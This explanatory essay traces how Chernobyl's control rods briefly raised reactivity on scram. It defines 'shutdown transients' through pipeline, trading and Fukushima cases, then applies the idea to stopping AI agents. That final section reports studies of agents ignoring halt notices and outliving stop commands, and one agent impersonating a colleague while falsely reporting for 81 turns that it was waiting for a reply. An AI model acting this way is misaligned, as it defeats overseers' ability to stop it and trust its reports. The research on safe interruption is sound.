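As an immediate measure, Cherkashov proposed that operators never fully withdraw more than 150 rods from an RBMK-1000 and keep the rest at least 0.5 m inside the core. The limit for the larger RBMK-1500 at Ignalina would be 130.

This limit would have been weak protection. At Unit 4 it would have kept only 37 of the upper rods in the core, and a rod lowered by 0.5 m still has about 0.75 m of water below its displacer. The Shteynberg commission calculated that operators could have obeyed the limit with an ORM of only 3 to 5 rods. That is below the 6 to 8 calculated for Unit 4 just before the accident, and far below the 15 at which the existing rules already required a shutdown. The new limit could still have helped alongside the 15-rod rule by reducing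 the number of channels with water at the bottom. But the plants never adopted it, and the IAEA's advisers wrote that the matter was apparently forgotten.

Cherkashov's other proposals would have done more. He suggested a longer joint between absorber and displacer, which would have moved the lower column of water out of the core, and a return to film-cooled rods without displacers, now that engineers had more experience with film cooling. His most radical idea was to reduce the height of the core to 6 m, which would also have saved uranium. He wrote that this work was already planned and had begun, but none of these changes had been made at Unit 4 by the time of the accident 26 months later.

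### Why the warnings did not lead to action

The IAEA's advisers found that people widely believed the dangerous conditions would never arise. The designers' explanation of the effect encouraged this belief. Cherkashov said reactivity would rise only if the neutron distribution was already shifted towards the bottom of the core. In *The Chernobyl Reactor*, Malko, a nuclear researcher at the National Academy of Sciences of Belarus, points out that this was wrong, because the distribution in Unit 4 was shifted upwards just before the operator pressed AZ-5. An engineer who applied Cherkashov's test that night would have concluded that the rods were safe. Malko thinks specialists never fully understood the effect because it appeared only occasionally, with certain neutron distributions.

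The designers also had not calculated how steam would affect reactivity below half power, the range that mattered most, and they set no lower limit on the reactor's operating power. Three-dimensional models of the neutrons and cooling water together became available only shortly before the accident, and the commission blamed outdated Soviet computing for part of the delay.

A miscalculation of how steam affects reactivity made the slow emergency system look adequate. In the original calculations, reactivity rose by up to 2β as the cooling water began to turn to steam, then became negative as the core emptied. This implied that a reactor that lost all its water would shut itself down, so the designers did not examine how the rods would perform during a leak. Later calculations showed a rise of about 5β instead. As late as August 1986, the Soviet experts told the IAEA that the large number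 of rods made up for their slow speed. But when nearly all the rods were at the top, having more of them only meant that more displacers pushed out water.

No independent body could catch these mistakes. Soviet rules required designers to list every departure from the safety regulations and get the regulator's approval for each. The safety report for Units 3 and 4 had no such list, yet three state supervisory bodies approved it in 1975. The commission later found breaches of nine articles of the nuclear safety regulations, including one that required the emergency buttons to stop the chain reaction quickly and reliably. Because the breaches had not been listed, nobody planned measures to compensate for them.

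Until 1984, the committee that supervised nuclear safety was a division of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design. In December 1984, less than eleven months after Cherkashov's letter, a government council approved a programme to bring existing RBMKs partly into line with the regulations. The experts who prepared the programme overlooked some of the characteristics that later contributed to the accident.

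The reactor's scientific managers later admitted a more general mistake. In 1990, A. K. Kalugin of the Kurchatov Institute wrote that many years of running military reactors without accidents had led to a deeply rooted belief that correct instructions alone guaranteed safety. The commission replied that the RBMK's instructions had not been correct either.

### What the operators had in front of them

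The instructions treated the ORM only as a guide to the distribution of power and left it out of their list of important operating parameters. No alarm or automatic shutdown depended on it. The design institute had reported in 1980 that a lower ORM shifted almost every influence on reactivity in a dangerous direction, but this finding was not added to the operating rules. One design document for a later stage of the Chernobyl plant allowed operation with an ORM as low as 10 rods.

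The operators also had no practical way to follow the margin as it changed. They could wait up to 15 minutes for the distant computer to calculate it, or they could read the depth of each partly inserted rod, correct it for an uneven scale and add up the results. Dyatlov said the computer took about five minutes, but he thought its result was useless whenever conditions in the reactor were changing. At low power the operators controlled the reactor largely by experience, and the IAEA's advisers estimated that an operator might have to make up to 1,000 control movements an hour.

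The instructions for a planned shutdown were written with little thought of the danger. Operators were to reduce the reactor to 160 MW of heat, then finish the shutdown with either the automatic power control or the AZ-5 button. This part of the instructions included nothing about checking or maintaining the ORM. If the margin had already fallen far below 15 rods by the time the operators noticed, a scram to comply with the 15-rod rule could have raised the power.

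Accounts differ on whether the operators knew about the effect. Malko writes that they knew of it and called it the "end-rods effect". The Shteynberg commission found that they had no idea the ORM determined whether the emergency system would work, and Dyatlov wrote that the reactor's documents never mentioned it. Both accounts could be true, since staff who had helped to calibrate rods may well have seen a small rise in reactivity at the start of a rod's travel without suspecting what a full scram could do. The head of the Chernobyl plant was on the mailing list for Cherkashov's letter, but the warning never became part of the operating instructions.

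### How much blame belonged to the operators

Dyatlov called the design "the sole reason" for the accident. He admitted that the staff had made one mistake, overlooking the fall in the ORM below 15, but he blamed this on the lack of a suitable instrument. He argued that the mistake should have led at worst to an unplanned shutdown with no damage. Documents showed that the institutes knew of the defect, but he doubted that they had clearly understood it, because their failure to act would otherwise be hard to explain. His explanation fits Cherkashov's letter, which treats the rise as a nuisance to be removed in due course.

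The IAEA's advisers withdrew several of the accusations they had repeated in 1986. No rule had forbidden running below 700 MW or using all eight pumps, although some pumps had exceeded their permitted flow. Normal procedures had allowed the staff to disable the automatic shutdown linked to the turbines. But the advisers still called critical actions of the operators "most ill judged". When the staff could not reach the planned power, they changed the test on the spot instead of stopping to think. They had run the reactor for about 11 hours with its emergency cooling system disconnected, which did not affect the accident but suggested a casual attitude to protection. They had also placed nearly all the rods where even properly designed ones would have been slow to act, which the advisers thought any responsible crew should avoid instinctively.

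This last criticism is the hardest for Dyatlov to answer, because the 15-rod rule existed and following it would have made a difference. By the commission's figures, a scram at 15 rods would have reduced reactivity, though only slowly, while one at 7 increased it. But the crew had been told that the rule protected the distribution of power, and they had good reason to expect the emergency system to work if that distribution went wrong. Their conduct helps explain why the reactor was in a dangerous state, but not why its shutdown system could make that state worse. The advisers themselves called it "reprehensible" that people had known of the defect for so long without removing it.

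### How the official explanation changed

On 1 May 1986, less than a week after the accident, V. P. Volkov, who led the Kurchatov Institute's research group on RBMK safety, wrote to the institute's director, A. P. Alexandrov. He blamed the accident on the design of the control rods and the large effect of steam on reactivity. On 9 May he also wrote to the country's leaders. Meanwhile, an official commission had proposed that a breakdown in the flow of cooling water had filled the fuel channels with steam. By the end of the month, a group of experts at the power ministry had also identified the rods as fundamentally faulty.

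Alexandrov, whose institute had scientific responsibility for the reactor, then chaired two meetings of a government science council, on 2 and 17 June. According to the Shteynberg commission, the council attributed the accident almost entirely to staff errors, which helped lead to the version presented abroad. At about the same time, while publicly blaming the operators, the authorities announced technical changes to correct the defect in the remaining RBMKs, including one that kept the rods from being withdrawn completely.

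In August 1986, the Soviet delegation told an IAEA meeting in Vienna that the main cause was an "extremely improbable combination" of rule violations by the staff. The delegation did not describe the defect in the control rods. The IAEA's advisers found the account plausible and did not look for alternatives. A later internal report by the Kurchatov Institute used almost the same sentence but added that deficiencies in the reactor and its control rods had emerged during the violations.

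Analysts outside the Soviet Union were the first to suggest the positive scram effect publicly. Soviet experts acknowledged it at another Vienna conference in 1987, but their report still supported the official account of the cause. In March 1990, a deputy director of the Kurchatov Institute and the heads of the design institute and the institute for nuclear plant operation signed a letter that listed the design of the rods among the factors in the accident. The Shteynberg commission published its findings in 1991. By the time the IAEA's advisers revised their 1986 report in 1992, writing that it would have been different if the Soviet delegation had revealed the features of the rods, Dyatlov had served nearly four years in prison.

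One of the two Soviet annexes to the 1992 report came from a working group led by the heads of the institutes involved. Cherkashov was on the committee that approved it. The annex admits that a scram could add reactivity when the ORM was too low, but it contains much less about who had known this, and when, than the commission's report does.

### The repairs

The first changes to the remaining RBMKs needed no new equipment for the rods. Engineers reset the upper stops so that most rods always stayed at least 1.2 m inside the core, past nearly all of the stretch where inserting them could add reactivity. During steady running, the operating reactivity margin (ORM) rose to between 43 and 48 rods, and operators had to shut the reactor down if it fell to 30, twice the old limit. They also got an ORM display in the control room and had to keep steady power at or above 700 MW.

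Over the next few years, engineers made more extensive changes. They installed new control rods that had longer absorbers and left no column of water at the bottom of the channel, and they modified the drives to cut full insertion time from 18 seconds to 12. They also added a separate fast-acting system of 24 rods, which move through gas in film-cooled channels, avoiding the drag of water. This system can remove more than 2β of reactivity in under 2.5 seconds, whereas a scram with the old rods and an ORM of 15 removed less than 1β in six seconds.

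Most of these ideas had been available before the accident:

| Measure | Earlier proposal | After the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Separate fast emergency system | Kurchatov Institute, 1976 | Tested in 1987–88, then installed in all operating RBMKs |
| Short rods inserted from below in a scram | Design institute, 1977 | Included in the improvement programme |
| Limit on complete withdrawal | Startup commissions and Kurchatov Institute, 1983; design institute, 1984 | Upper stops reset in 1986 |
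| No water column below the displacer | Startup commissions and Kurchatov Institute, 1983 | New rods fitted |
| Film-cooled rod channels | Early design; proposed again in 1983 and 1984 | Used for the fast emergency system |

To weaken the effect of steam, engineers put 80 to 90 fixed absorbers back into each core. This reduced the reactivity that losing all the cooling water would add, from 4β–5β to about 1β. The extra absorbers also made it harder to sustain the chain reaction, so the plants began switching from fuel with 2% uranium-235 to fuel with 2.4%. The IAEA's advisers cautioned that the benefit would last only if operators did not keep each load of the richer fuel in the core for longer, because plutonium would build up and strengthen the steam effect again.

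The advisers relied on their Soviet colleagues' word for much of this programme. The Soviet working group reported that when it reran its models from the same initial states with the improved reactor, the reactor shut down fast enough. Those models had failed to reproduce the alarms three seconds into the original accident, so full-scale tests of the fast system at the Ignalina and Leningrad plants are better evidence. These tests confirmed the system's designed speed and strength on working reactors.

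## What a shutdown transient is, and what it is not

The repairs changed how an RBMK behaved in the first seconds after a scram. To look for the same problem in other systems, we need a description of it that does not depend on rods or neutrons.

### Comparing two curves

Suppose someone stops a system at time zero. Let h_stop(t) be the hazard at a later time t, and let h_none(t) be the hazard at that same time if nobody had done anything. Hazard here means the chance of serious harm per unit of time, or some measurable stand-in, such as the power in the hottest part of a reactor core. The effect of the stop is the difference:

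Δh(t) = h_stop(t) − h_none(t)

A shutdown transient is a period after a stop in which Δh is positive, followed by a lasting period in which it is negative. On a graph, the curve for the stopped system runs above the curve for the untouched system for a while, then drops below it and stays there. The definition measures time from when someone stops the system, so it leaves out any hazard that arises earlier because a system expects to be stopped.

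A stop's effect is the difference between the hazard that follows it and the hazard there would have been without it. People can measure the hazard just before the stop, but using it as the baseline can mislead in either direction. Suppose the hazard is 10 when an operator acts, and a fault would drive it to 40 a minute later. If the stop holds it to 15, the hazard has risen by 5 but is 25 lower than it would have been. If instead the disturbance was already dying away and the hazard would have fallen to 2 within the minute, a stop that leaves it at 6 seems to have reduced the hazard by 4, although it is 4 higher than it would have been without the stop.

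Nobody can observe the right baseline, which is the power the reactor would have produced if the operator had not pressed AZ-5. Much of the argument about what started the Chernobyl surge is about this baseline. Power was steady before the operator pressed AZ-5, which suggests that an untouched reactor would have carried on for at least a little longer. The baseline is harder to estimate over minutes or hours, because another fault could have set off much the same accident.

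This baseline shows only whether a stop has a transient. Choosing between two ways of stopping requires comparing them with each other, and a stop with a bad transient may still be the best one available.

How much a transient matters depends partly on how high Δh rises and how long it stays positive. If harm accumulates steadily, like money lost per minute, the added harm is the area under the curve, and a brief rise may be acceptable in exchange for a large fall later. This no longer holds if the rise causes damage that can't be reversed, such as the breakup of reactor fuel, which remains broken after the power drops. The threshold for such damage applies to the total hazard, h_stop, so even a small Δh can push a system past it if the system is already close.

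At Unit 4 the control rods jammed about halfway down, so the fall in power never came. Strictly, then, the definition describes how a stop would proceed if nothing broke.

### Inverse response

Control engineers have long studied systems that start off in the wrong direction. They call this inverse response, or more formally non-minimum-phase behaviour. In the handout *Plants with right half-plane zeros*, Feron (2004) compares how far the rear of two shopping carts moves sideways from its lane when the shopper turns. The rear moves the intended way from the start if the swivelling wheels are at the front, but first swings the other way if they are at the back.

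The water level in a boiler is a closer analogy to the reactor. Extra heat eventually lowers the level by boiling water away, but at first it raises the level because the new steam bubbles take up room. Both effects start at once, but the one in the wrong direction is faster, and the slower one eventually outweighs it.

A formula with invented numbers reproduces this pattern:

Δh(t) = 2(1 − e^(−t)) − 10(1 − e^(−t/20))

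The harmful term grows towards 2 with a time constant of 1, so it covers about 63% of the distance in one unit of time. The protective term grows towards 10, but its time constant is 20. At the start, the harmful term adds hazard at a rate of 2 per unit of time, while the protective term removes only 10/20 = 0.5. Hazard therefore rises until the two rates are equal, when 2e^(−t) = 0.5e^(−t/20). This happens at t = (ln 4)/0.95, or about 1.5, when Δh is about +0.83. Δh then falls, crossing zero near t = 4.4 and settling at −8. If harm simply accumulates, the later reduction has made up for the early excess by about t = 8.

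Engineers can recognise this behaviour without drawing the curve. In their notation, which replaces time with a variable s, the two terms combine into a single fraction:

(30s − 8) / ((s + 1)(20s + 1))

The numerator is zero when s = 8/30, or about 0.27. Engineers call this value a zero of the system. Bieda and Grygiel cite the general rule that a response starts in the wrong direction if and only if the system has an odd number of real, positive zeros. This system has exactly one, so its response starts in the wrong direction.

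Toronto Metropolitan University's textbook page *The Effect of a Non-Minimum Phase Zero on the 2nd Order System* splits such a response differently, into an ordinary response minus a multiple of its rate of change. The subtracted part is large while the ordinary response is changing quickly and shrinks as it settles, so the wrong-way movement comes early.

Changing the numbers in the formula shows which remedies work:

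| Change | Highest Δh | Final Δh |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.83 | −8 |
| Harmful term halved, from 2 to 1 | +0.16 | −9 |
| Harmful term cut to 0.4 | No rise | −9.6 |
| Protective term doubled to 20, at the same speed | +0.32 | −18 |
| Protective time constant cut from 20 to 4 | No rise | −8 |
| Original stop applied evenly over 10 units of time | +0.23 | −8 |

The RBMK repairs used both remedies that remove the rise. The redesigned control rods reduced the harmful term, while faster drives and the separate fast shutdown system shortened the protective term's time constant. Doubling the protective term without speeding it up is much less effective at removing the rise, even though it more than doubles the final benefit.

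The last row of the table assumes that the effects of many small steps simply add up. Acting gradually then cuts the peak by almost three-quarters, which could keep a system below a dangerous threshold. The price is delay. Δh stays positive until about t = 8, and the full benefit arrives later, so a gradual stop can be the worse choice when the untouched hazard is climbing fast. (Rules for emergency stops on machinery deal with a similar choice between cutting power at once and slowing the machine first.)

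The formula's one serious limitation as a model of Chernobyl is that it has no term that acts like steam, which could turn a modest movement in the wrong direction into a much larger one. The formula's harmful term can never exceed 2, however long the rise lasts.

### Valves that close too fast

Pipelines provide a test of the definition outside reactors. A valve that closes on moving liquid has to bring the column of liquid behind it to rest, and this raises the pressure. If the valve closes almost instantly, the standard estimate is:

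pressure rise = density × speed of the pressure wave × speed the liquid loses

In round figures, with a liquid density of 500 kg per cubic metre, a wave speed of 1,000 m per second and a flow speed of 4 m per second, the pressure rise is 2 million pascals, about 20 times atmospheric pressure. A closure counts as sudden if it finishes before the pressure wave has travelled to the far end of the pipe and back. On a 40 km line that takes 80 seconds, so even a valve that takes a minute to close can produce the whole surge.

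Designers of gas tankers allow for this in their emergency shutdown systems. SIGTTO's *ESD Systems* (2021), guidance from an international society of gas tanker and terminal operators, recommends that emergency valves "close as quickly as possible, taking surge pressures into account". The international code for these ships sets a maximum closing time of 30 seconds, and SIGTTO suggests 25 to 30 seconds for the ship's valves. Terminals also have emergency release systems, which free the loading arm if a ship drifts out of position, and SIGTTO advises them never to close the valves on these systems in under 5 seconds.

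The order in which valves close also matters. In SIGTTO's suggested timings, the valve nearer the source of the flow closes first. A terminal loading a ship shuts its own valves in 10 to 15 seconds to keep the surge on its own side, because ships are generally not built to withstand it. When a ship is unloading, its valves close before the terminal's.

A pipeline accident in Bellingham, Washington, shows what a surge can do. The main account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Pipeline Rupture and Subsequent Fire in Bellingham, Washington, June 10, 1999* (2002). The Olympic Pipe Line Company was sending gasoline through a 16-inch pipe when a controller began switching the delivery point, which normally raises the pressure. The controller tried to start another pump to relieve the pressure, but the control computer failed to carry out the command. As pressure rose at the company's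 Bayview terminal, its inlet valve closed. Just upstream of the valve, the pressure went from 215 to 1,494 pounds per square inch in about a minute.

The pipe then ruptured and released about 237,000 gallons of gasoline into a creek. The gasoline caught fire about an hour and a half later. Two ten-year-old boys and an eighteen-year-old man died.

The valve had worked as intended. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* explains that the pipeline could run at much higher pressures than the terminal could withstand, so Olympic had set the valve to close in about 60 seconds if the pressure inside the terminal reached 700 psi. A relief valve should have diverted gasoline before that point, but the supplier had configured it for low pressures. When it opened too early during the first filling of the terminal, a mechanic replaced its spring with an identical one and compressed it so far that the relief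 valve could no longer open reliably. The mechanic then repeatedly tested the pilot, the small device that triggers the relief valve, and it opened at the correct pressure each time. Like an ordinary full scram of an RBMK, these tests succeeded because they did not reproduce the conditions in which the system could fail.

For the pipe upstream, closing the valve fits the definition of a shutdown transient. It raised the pressure there well above what it would have been with the valve open, and an intact line would have become safer once the pumps had stopped. At the terminal, the closure lowered the hazard from the start, so anyone applying the definition has to say which part of the system the two hazard curves measure. Whether the closure fits the definition for the pipe and terminal together depends on how well the terminal's piping would have withstood more than 700 psi.

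Bellingham also shows why the threshold matters as much as the height of the rise. A construction company had damaged the pipe in 1994, and the NTSB found that an undamaged pipe would probably have withstood the same pressure. The NTSB also thought that a controller with working computers might have slowed the flow enough to reduce the surge when the valve closed.

### Knight Capital's faulty trading

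On 1 August 2012, the American brokerage Knight Capital made a fault worse by removing software from computers that were working correctly. The details come from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings.

Knight's order-routing program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the part of the program that counted completed trades, without checking whether Power Peg would still stop when it should. New code was to replace Power Peg in July 2012, and the same signal would switch it on. A technician installed the new code on seven servers but missed the eighth.

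When the market opened, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in the other 74. It lost more than $460 million. Prices moved by more than 10% in 37 stocks in which Knight accounted for over half of all trading.

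While the orders were still going out, Knight's staff uninstalled the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly. Undoing the latest change is a natural response when a fault appears right after an update. But without the new code, incoming orders activated Power Peg on those servers too, and the SEC found that this "worsened the problem". If Knight's system spread orders evenly, the share reaching Power Peg would have risen from one in eight to all of them. The SEC's order doesn't give the time of the removal or the part of the loss that followed it, so the damage from this decision is unknown.

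Knight's losses were already growing before the removal, so the baseline should include the losses the eighth server would have caused anyway. Δh was still positive, because seven more servers had begun to malfunction.

Knight nevertheless fails the second half of the definition. An RBMK's rods would eventually have shut the reactor down if they had been fully inserted, but removing the new code could never have ended the faulty trading, because it left Power Peg running on every server. The removal was a mistaken repair that raised the hazard, and only some other action could lower it. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the orders, but Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally. The SEC said the technical staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

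One similarity to Chernobyl is that people took a protective action without understanding a condition that its effect depended on. At Chernobyl that condition was the position of the rods, and in this case it was the old code on the servers.

### Other ways a stop can fail or do harm

A stop may do nothing, leaving Δh at zero. During the Bellingham accident, the controller could not shut down a pump at another station remotely and had to phone an electrician there to do it. Automatic valves can also fail to act. Some natural gas companies told the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, that adjusting a valve's pressure sensor to avoid accidental closures may prevent the valve from closing in a real emergency. If a fault is growing, a stop that does nothing can look harmful to the people watching, because the hazard keeps rising after they act.

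A stop may also work too slowly. PHMSA's *Valve Installation and Minimum Rupture Detection Standards* (2020), a presentation by the US pipeline safety regulator, records that it took 2.5 hours to cut off the gas after an accident in Edison, New Jersey, in 1994. In Marshall, Michigan, in 2010, an oil spill continued for 18 hours before the operator confirmed the rupture and began to respond. Until the valves close, the outcome is the same as if nobody had tried to stop the flow, and afterwards it is better, so Δh never becomes positive. An RBMK scram was both slow and initially harmful, and faster drives helped with both problems. A faster valve, by contrast, reduces the spill from a broken pipe but can cause a surge on a liquid pipeline that a slower valve would have avoided.

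Some hazard can remain after a stop has worked. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake triggered automatic scrams at the three running reactors of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and their chain reactions stopped. But radioactive material in the fuel kept producing decay heat, which is about 6 or 7% of full power just after a shutdown and roughly half a percent a day later. Less than an hour after the earthquake, a tsunami flooded the plant and disabled most of the power supply for cooling, and all three cores melted. The scrams did not cause the meltdowns, because reactors still running at full power would have produced far more heat when the cooling failed.

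The reactors still needed cooling after the chain reaction stopped, so they were not in a safe state, a condition in which people can leave a system without harm growing.

Pipelines pose a similar problem on a smaller scale. In one accident that the GAO describes, automatic valves closed within a minute of a gas pipe rupturing, but the 20 miles of pipe between them held enough gas to feed the fire for several hours. Liquid can keep draining from a break at a low point for some time after the valves on both sides have closed, according to the National Academies' *Ensuring Timely Pipeline Shutdowns in Emergencies* (2024). At Bellingham, Olympic estimated that about two-thirds of the lost gasoline drained out of the line and the rest escaped when the controller, unaware of the break, restarted the pumps.

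Losing a service can harm people who depend on it. In another of the GAO's examples, a valve on a gas pipeline in New Jersey closed by accident and reduced supplies to customers in New York City during high winter demand. A cold home is a different hazard from the fires and explosions that such valves are meant to limit. It also lasts as long as the gas is off, because nothing in the stop itself later reduces it. It is therefore a harm to weigh against the benefit of stopping. Fear of this harm can delay a necessary stop. Gas companies told the GAO that they generally seek confirmation of an accident before shutting a line down. Lost service belongs in Δh only when it affects the hazard under study, as when cutting a plant's electricity also stops the pumps that cool it.

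The New Jersey closure was also a mistake. A mistaken stop has no fault to end, so no later benefit offsets the harm. A shutdown transient comes from the way a stop works, so it occurs whether or not the decision to stop was right. Mistaken stops can therefore reveal one before an emergency does. The inlet valve at Bayview had closed unintentionally several times before the accident, and the NTSB listed Olympic's failure to find out why among the probable causes. On a liquid pipeline, an accidental closure can burst the pipe. The liquid pipeline operators who spoke to the GAO said that, because of this risk, they either did not consider automatic shutoff valves or did not usually install them.

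## Stopping an AI agent partway through a task

Many ordinary computing jobs make a system less safe for a few minutes. For example, an administrator updating a server may have to open its firewall to fetch the new software. If an AI agent is doing the job, a hard stop cuts it off at once and can leave the system unsafe. A staged stop brings the work to a safe state before cutting the agent off.

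A hard stop causes a true shutdown transient only if what it leaves behind adds hazard at first and something later outweighs that added hazard. This later effect can occur because someone cleans up what was left behind, or because the agent would have done more and more damage if it had kept running.

### What a hard stop can leave behind

The simplest thing a hard stop can leave behind is a disabled protection, such as a firewall that the agent switched off temporarily. The agent would have switched it back on a few commands later, but the stop leaves it off. The harm is a true transient only if someone notices and restores the protection.

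However, not every agent restores what it has changed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague a question over the office chat as part of its task. The agent gave its own account the colleague's name, sent the question to somebody else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. It had still not changed the name back when the run ended, so a hard stop just after the renaming would also have left the wrong name in place but would not have increased the hazard.

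Half-written data, like a disabled protection, is a hazard until someone fixes it, but the damage can also spread to other systems. Suppose someone stops an agent halfway through converting a shop's price list from dollars to euros. The billing program then reads the mixed list and sends out wrong invoices. Correcting the list ends the transient, but customers still have the wrong invoices.

A lock reserves a file or other shared resource so that only one program can change it at a time. A program that crashes or is killed while holding a lock may never release it. *Sema Code* (2026) describes crude timeouts that kill a process without freeing the shared command shell, which then blocks all later work. This usually causes a loss of service rather than a transient, but it can prolong a transient if the lock also blocks the repair. In *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a leftover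 lock file prevented an agent from repairing a half-finished change in the version-control program Git.

An agent may also have started background jobs, or sub-agents that handle part of the task, and stopping the main agent does not necessarily stop them. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested three coding agents. Claude Code's command for stopping a task reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running in all five trials. Codex stopped its task cleanly, and Gemini's agent had no stop command for background tasks. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, found that in six widely used frameworks for building agents, an action could still take effect after the framework had reported the cancellation. Whether it did depended on details an operator would rarely know, such as how the tool's code ran.

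A process that survives the stop usually does what it would have done anyway, so Δh is zero and the stop has simply failed. Δh is positive if the main agent would have corrected its helpers or called them off, because they now run unsupervised. The increase is a true transient if the helpers soon finish. If they run indefinitely, the case is closer to Knight Capital's mistaken repair, which left the fault running. An operator who believes a report that the stop succeeded may also start repairing files that the surviving process is still changing.

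Even a careful operator can struggle to tell whether everything has stopped. In *Prime Agent* (2026), for instance, sessions keep running after the user's program disconnects. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) warns that a confirmed cancellation, a revoked access token or an ended process does not prove that all work has finished. Scheduled tasks, messages in transit and credentials derived from the original ones may still cause changes.

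Automatic restarts can undo a stop. Services that have to stay available often restart failed programs, and a hard stop can look like a failure. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI 'Kill Switch' Is Harder Than It Sounds* points out that software shut down in one data centre may start again in another while queued tasks continue. A restart that only resumes the work restores the original hazard, but it adds harm if the agent repeats something it has already done. In Khan's tests, the Python and JavaScript versions of the framework LangGraph carried out an action twice when a paused run resumed, while three other frameworks kept a record that the action was complete. If the action is a payment, the customer pays twice. This harm is lasting, not a transient, because the extra charge remains until somebody refunds it.

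A hard stop can also destroy the records that people need to work out what happened. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes an engine that stopped correctly but then crashed on exit, skipping its end-of-session routines. Some users in Khan's collection of bug reports lost whatever a cancelled run had not yet saved. Missing records make other leftovers harder to find, which lengthens any transient those leftovers cause, but they do not raise the hazard by themselves.

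### An illustrative calculation

In this invented example, an agent patches a company's servers 20 at a time, with staggered starts. Each server takes 2 minutes. The agent opens the firewall at the start, closes it after 1.5 minutes and spends the last half-minute on checks. At any moment, about three-quarters of the 20 servers, or 15, have open firewalls.

Someone suspects a mistake and cuts the agent off, leaving the 15 firewalls open. If nobody notices for 6 hours, the exposure is

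15 servers × 360 minutes = 5,400 server-minutes.

Suppose instead that the agent finishes the servers it is working on and starts no others. The open firewalls have an average of 0.75 minutes left before they close, which gives

15 servers × 0.75 minutes ≈ 11 server-minutes.

The hard stop causes almost 500 times as much exposure. It would cause less exposure than finishing only if someone closed the firewalls within 45 seconds.

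Whether the hard stop has a transient depends on how much of the job remained. If this was the last batch, the hard stop keeps 15 firewalls open when the number would otherwise have fallen to zero within 90 seconds. If hundreds of servers were still waiting, the agent would have kept about 15 firewalls open at a time anyway, so the count would be the same until the job was due to end. Even then, the count would understate the harm, because an attacker has hours to find the same 15 servers instead of 90 seconds to find each one.

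### The risk of letting the agent finish

The figure of 11 server-minutes holds only if the agent finishes correctly, but someone stopped it because they suspected an error. If the agent has misunderstood its task, or an attacker is controlling it, letting it run for two more minutes could add far more exposure. Suppose it opened 1,000 more firewalls in that time and they stayed open for 6 hours, an exposure of 360,000 server-minutes. Letting it finish would then be worse on average than stopping it if the chance of this were above about 1.5%.

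The agent may also ignore a request to stop. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, gave agents a routine server check and sent them a halt notice after their first or second command. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini carried on in all 40 runs. In the 20 runs where the notice arrived as a message in the conversation, they acknowledged it and carried on. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of its runs. These are old models, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. In all 120 trials, across six models, software outside the model ended the run when the notice appeared. But this is a hard stop, so it can leave the firewalls open.

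Researchers disagree about what an agent should do in this position. Under Munirathinam's proposed standard, it should complete only "the minimal step needed to leave a safe state". A test scenario in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) requires the agent to make no further changes once a stop signal is active. An agent that closed its 15 firewalls after the signal would comply with Munirathinam's standard but fail the *ForesightSafety-SAGE* test if the test is read literally.

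A simple program separate from the agent could close the firewalls instead. This avoids relying on a suspect agent, but the program needs a reliable list of what the agent has opened. Li and colleagues found that coding agents write their own activity logs to files that their tools can change, so the list would have to come from a source other than those logs.

### Abortable plans

Designers can also prepare for an interruption before the task begins. Yudkowsky, in *Abortable plans*, a wiki page last updated in March 2016, describes plans that people can easily abort with very little further effect on the world. In the page's example, an AI told to paint a car pink builds self-replicating nanomachines to do it. A shutdown button could stop the AI itself, but the nanomachines might carry on. With an abort button, the AI would have built the nanomachines so that a single instruction, given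 at any time, made them all destroy themselves.

The condition applies to the unfinished plan and the abort steps taken together. For every moment t in the plan,

impact(steps completed by t, followed by the abort steps) should be as small as possible.

This requirement is demanding because it applies at every moment. The patching job is not abortable while a firewall is open unless someone has prepared a way to close the firewall without finishing the job. The turbine test at Chernobyl had a similar gap if, as the Shteynberg commission thought, the emergency system had become unsafe to use well before the test began.

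An abort step is itself an action that something has to carry out. In the nanomachine example, the AI designs both the machines and their self-destruction, so people who decided to stop the AI would be relying on its work to do so. Some steps, such as emailing a customer, can't be undone, but a planner can put them last so that the rest of the job can be aborted for as long as possible.

### Transactions and compensating actions

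Databases solve part of this problem with transactions, which group several changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. If a hard stop ends a program halfway through a transaction, the database discards the incomplete changes. This protects only what is inside the database, but an agent's task may also involve files, emails and other companies' services. Li and colleagues list the lack of an all-or-nothing mechanism for the whole task among the most urgent gaps in current agents.

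For jobs that span several systems, programmers pair each step with a compensating action that reverses its effect, such as a refund for a payment, and the software runs these actions if the job fails. *POLAR* (2026) traces current agent versions of this idea to a 1987 paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem. The SagaLLM system prepares the compensating actions when it builds the workflow. STRATUS keeps a stack of completed actions for a separate "undo agent" to reverse. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains that the order of reversal matters because other agents may already have used data that the failed agent produced.

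*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes several ways compensation can go wrong. In its example, an agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, the total is over budget, and the software cancels the trip. It gets the hotel money back, but the flight is non-refundable. If the software loses contact during a payment and issues a refund without checking whether the payment went through, it may refund money that nobody paid. Compensation also cannot undo what outsiders have already done in response, such as when a supplier acts on an offer before the agent withdraws it.

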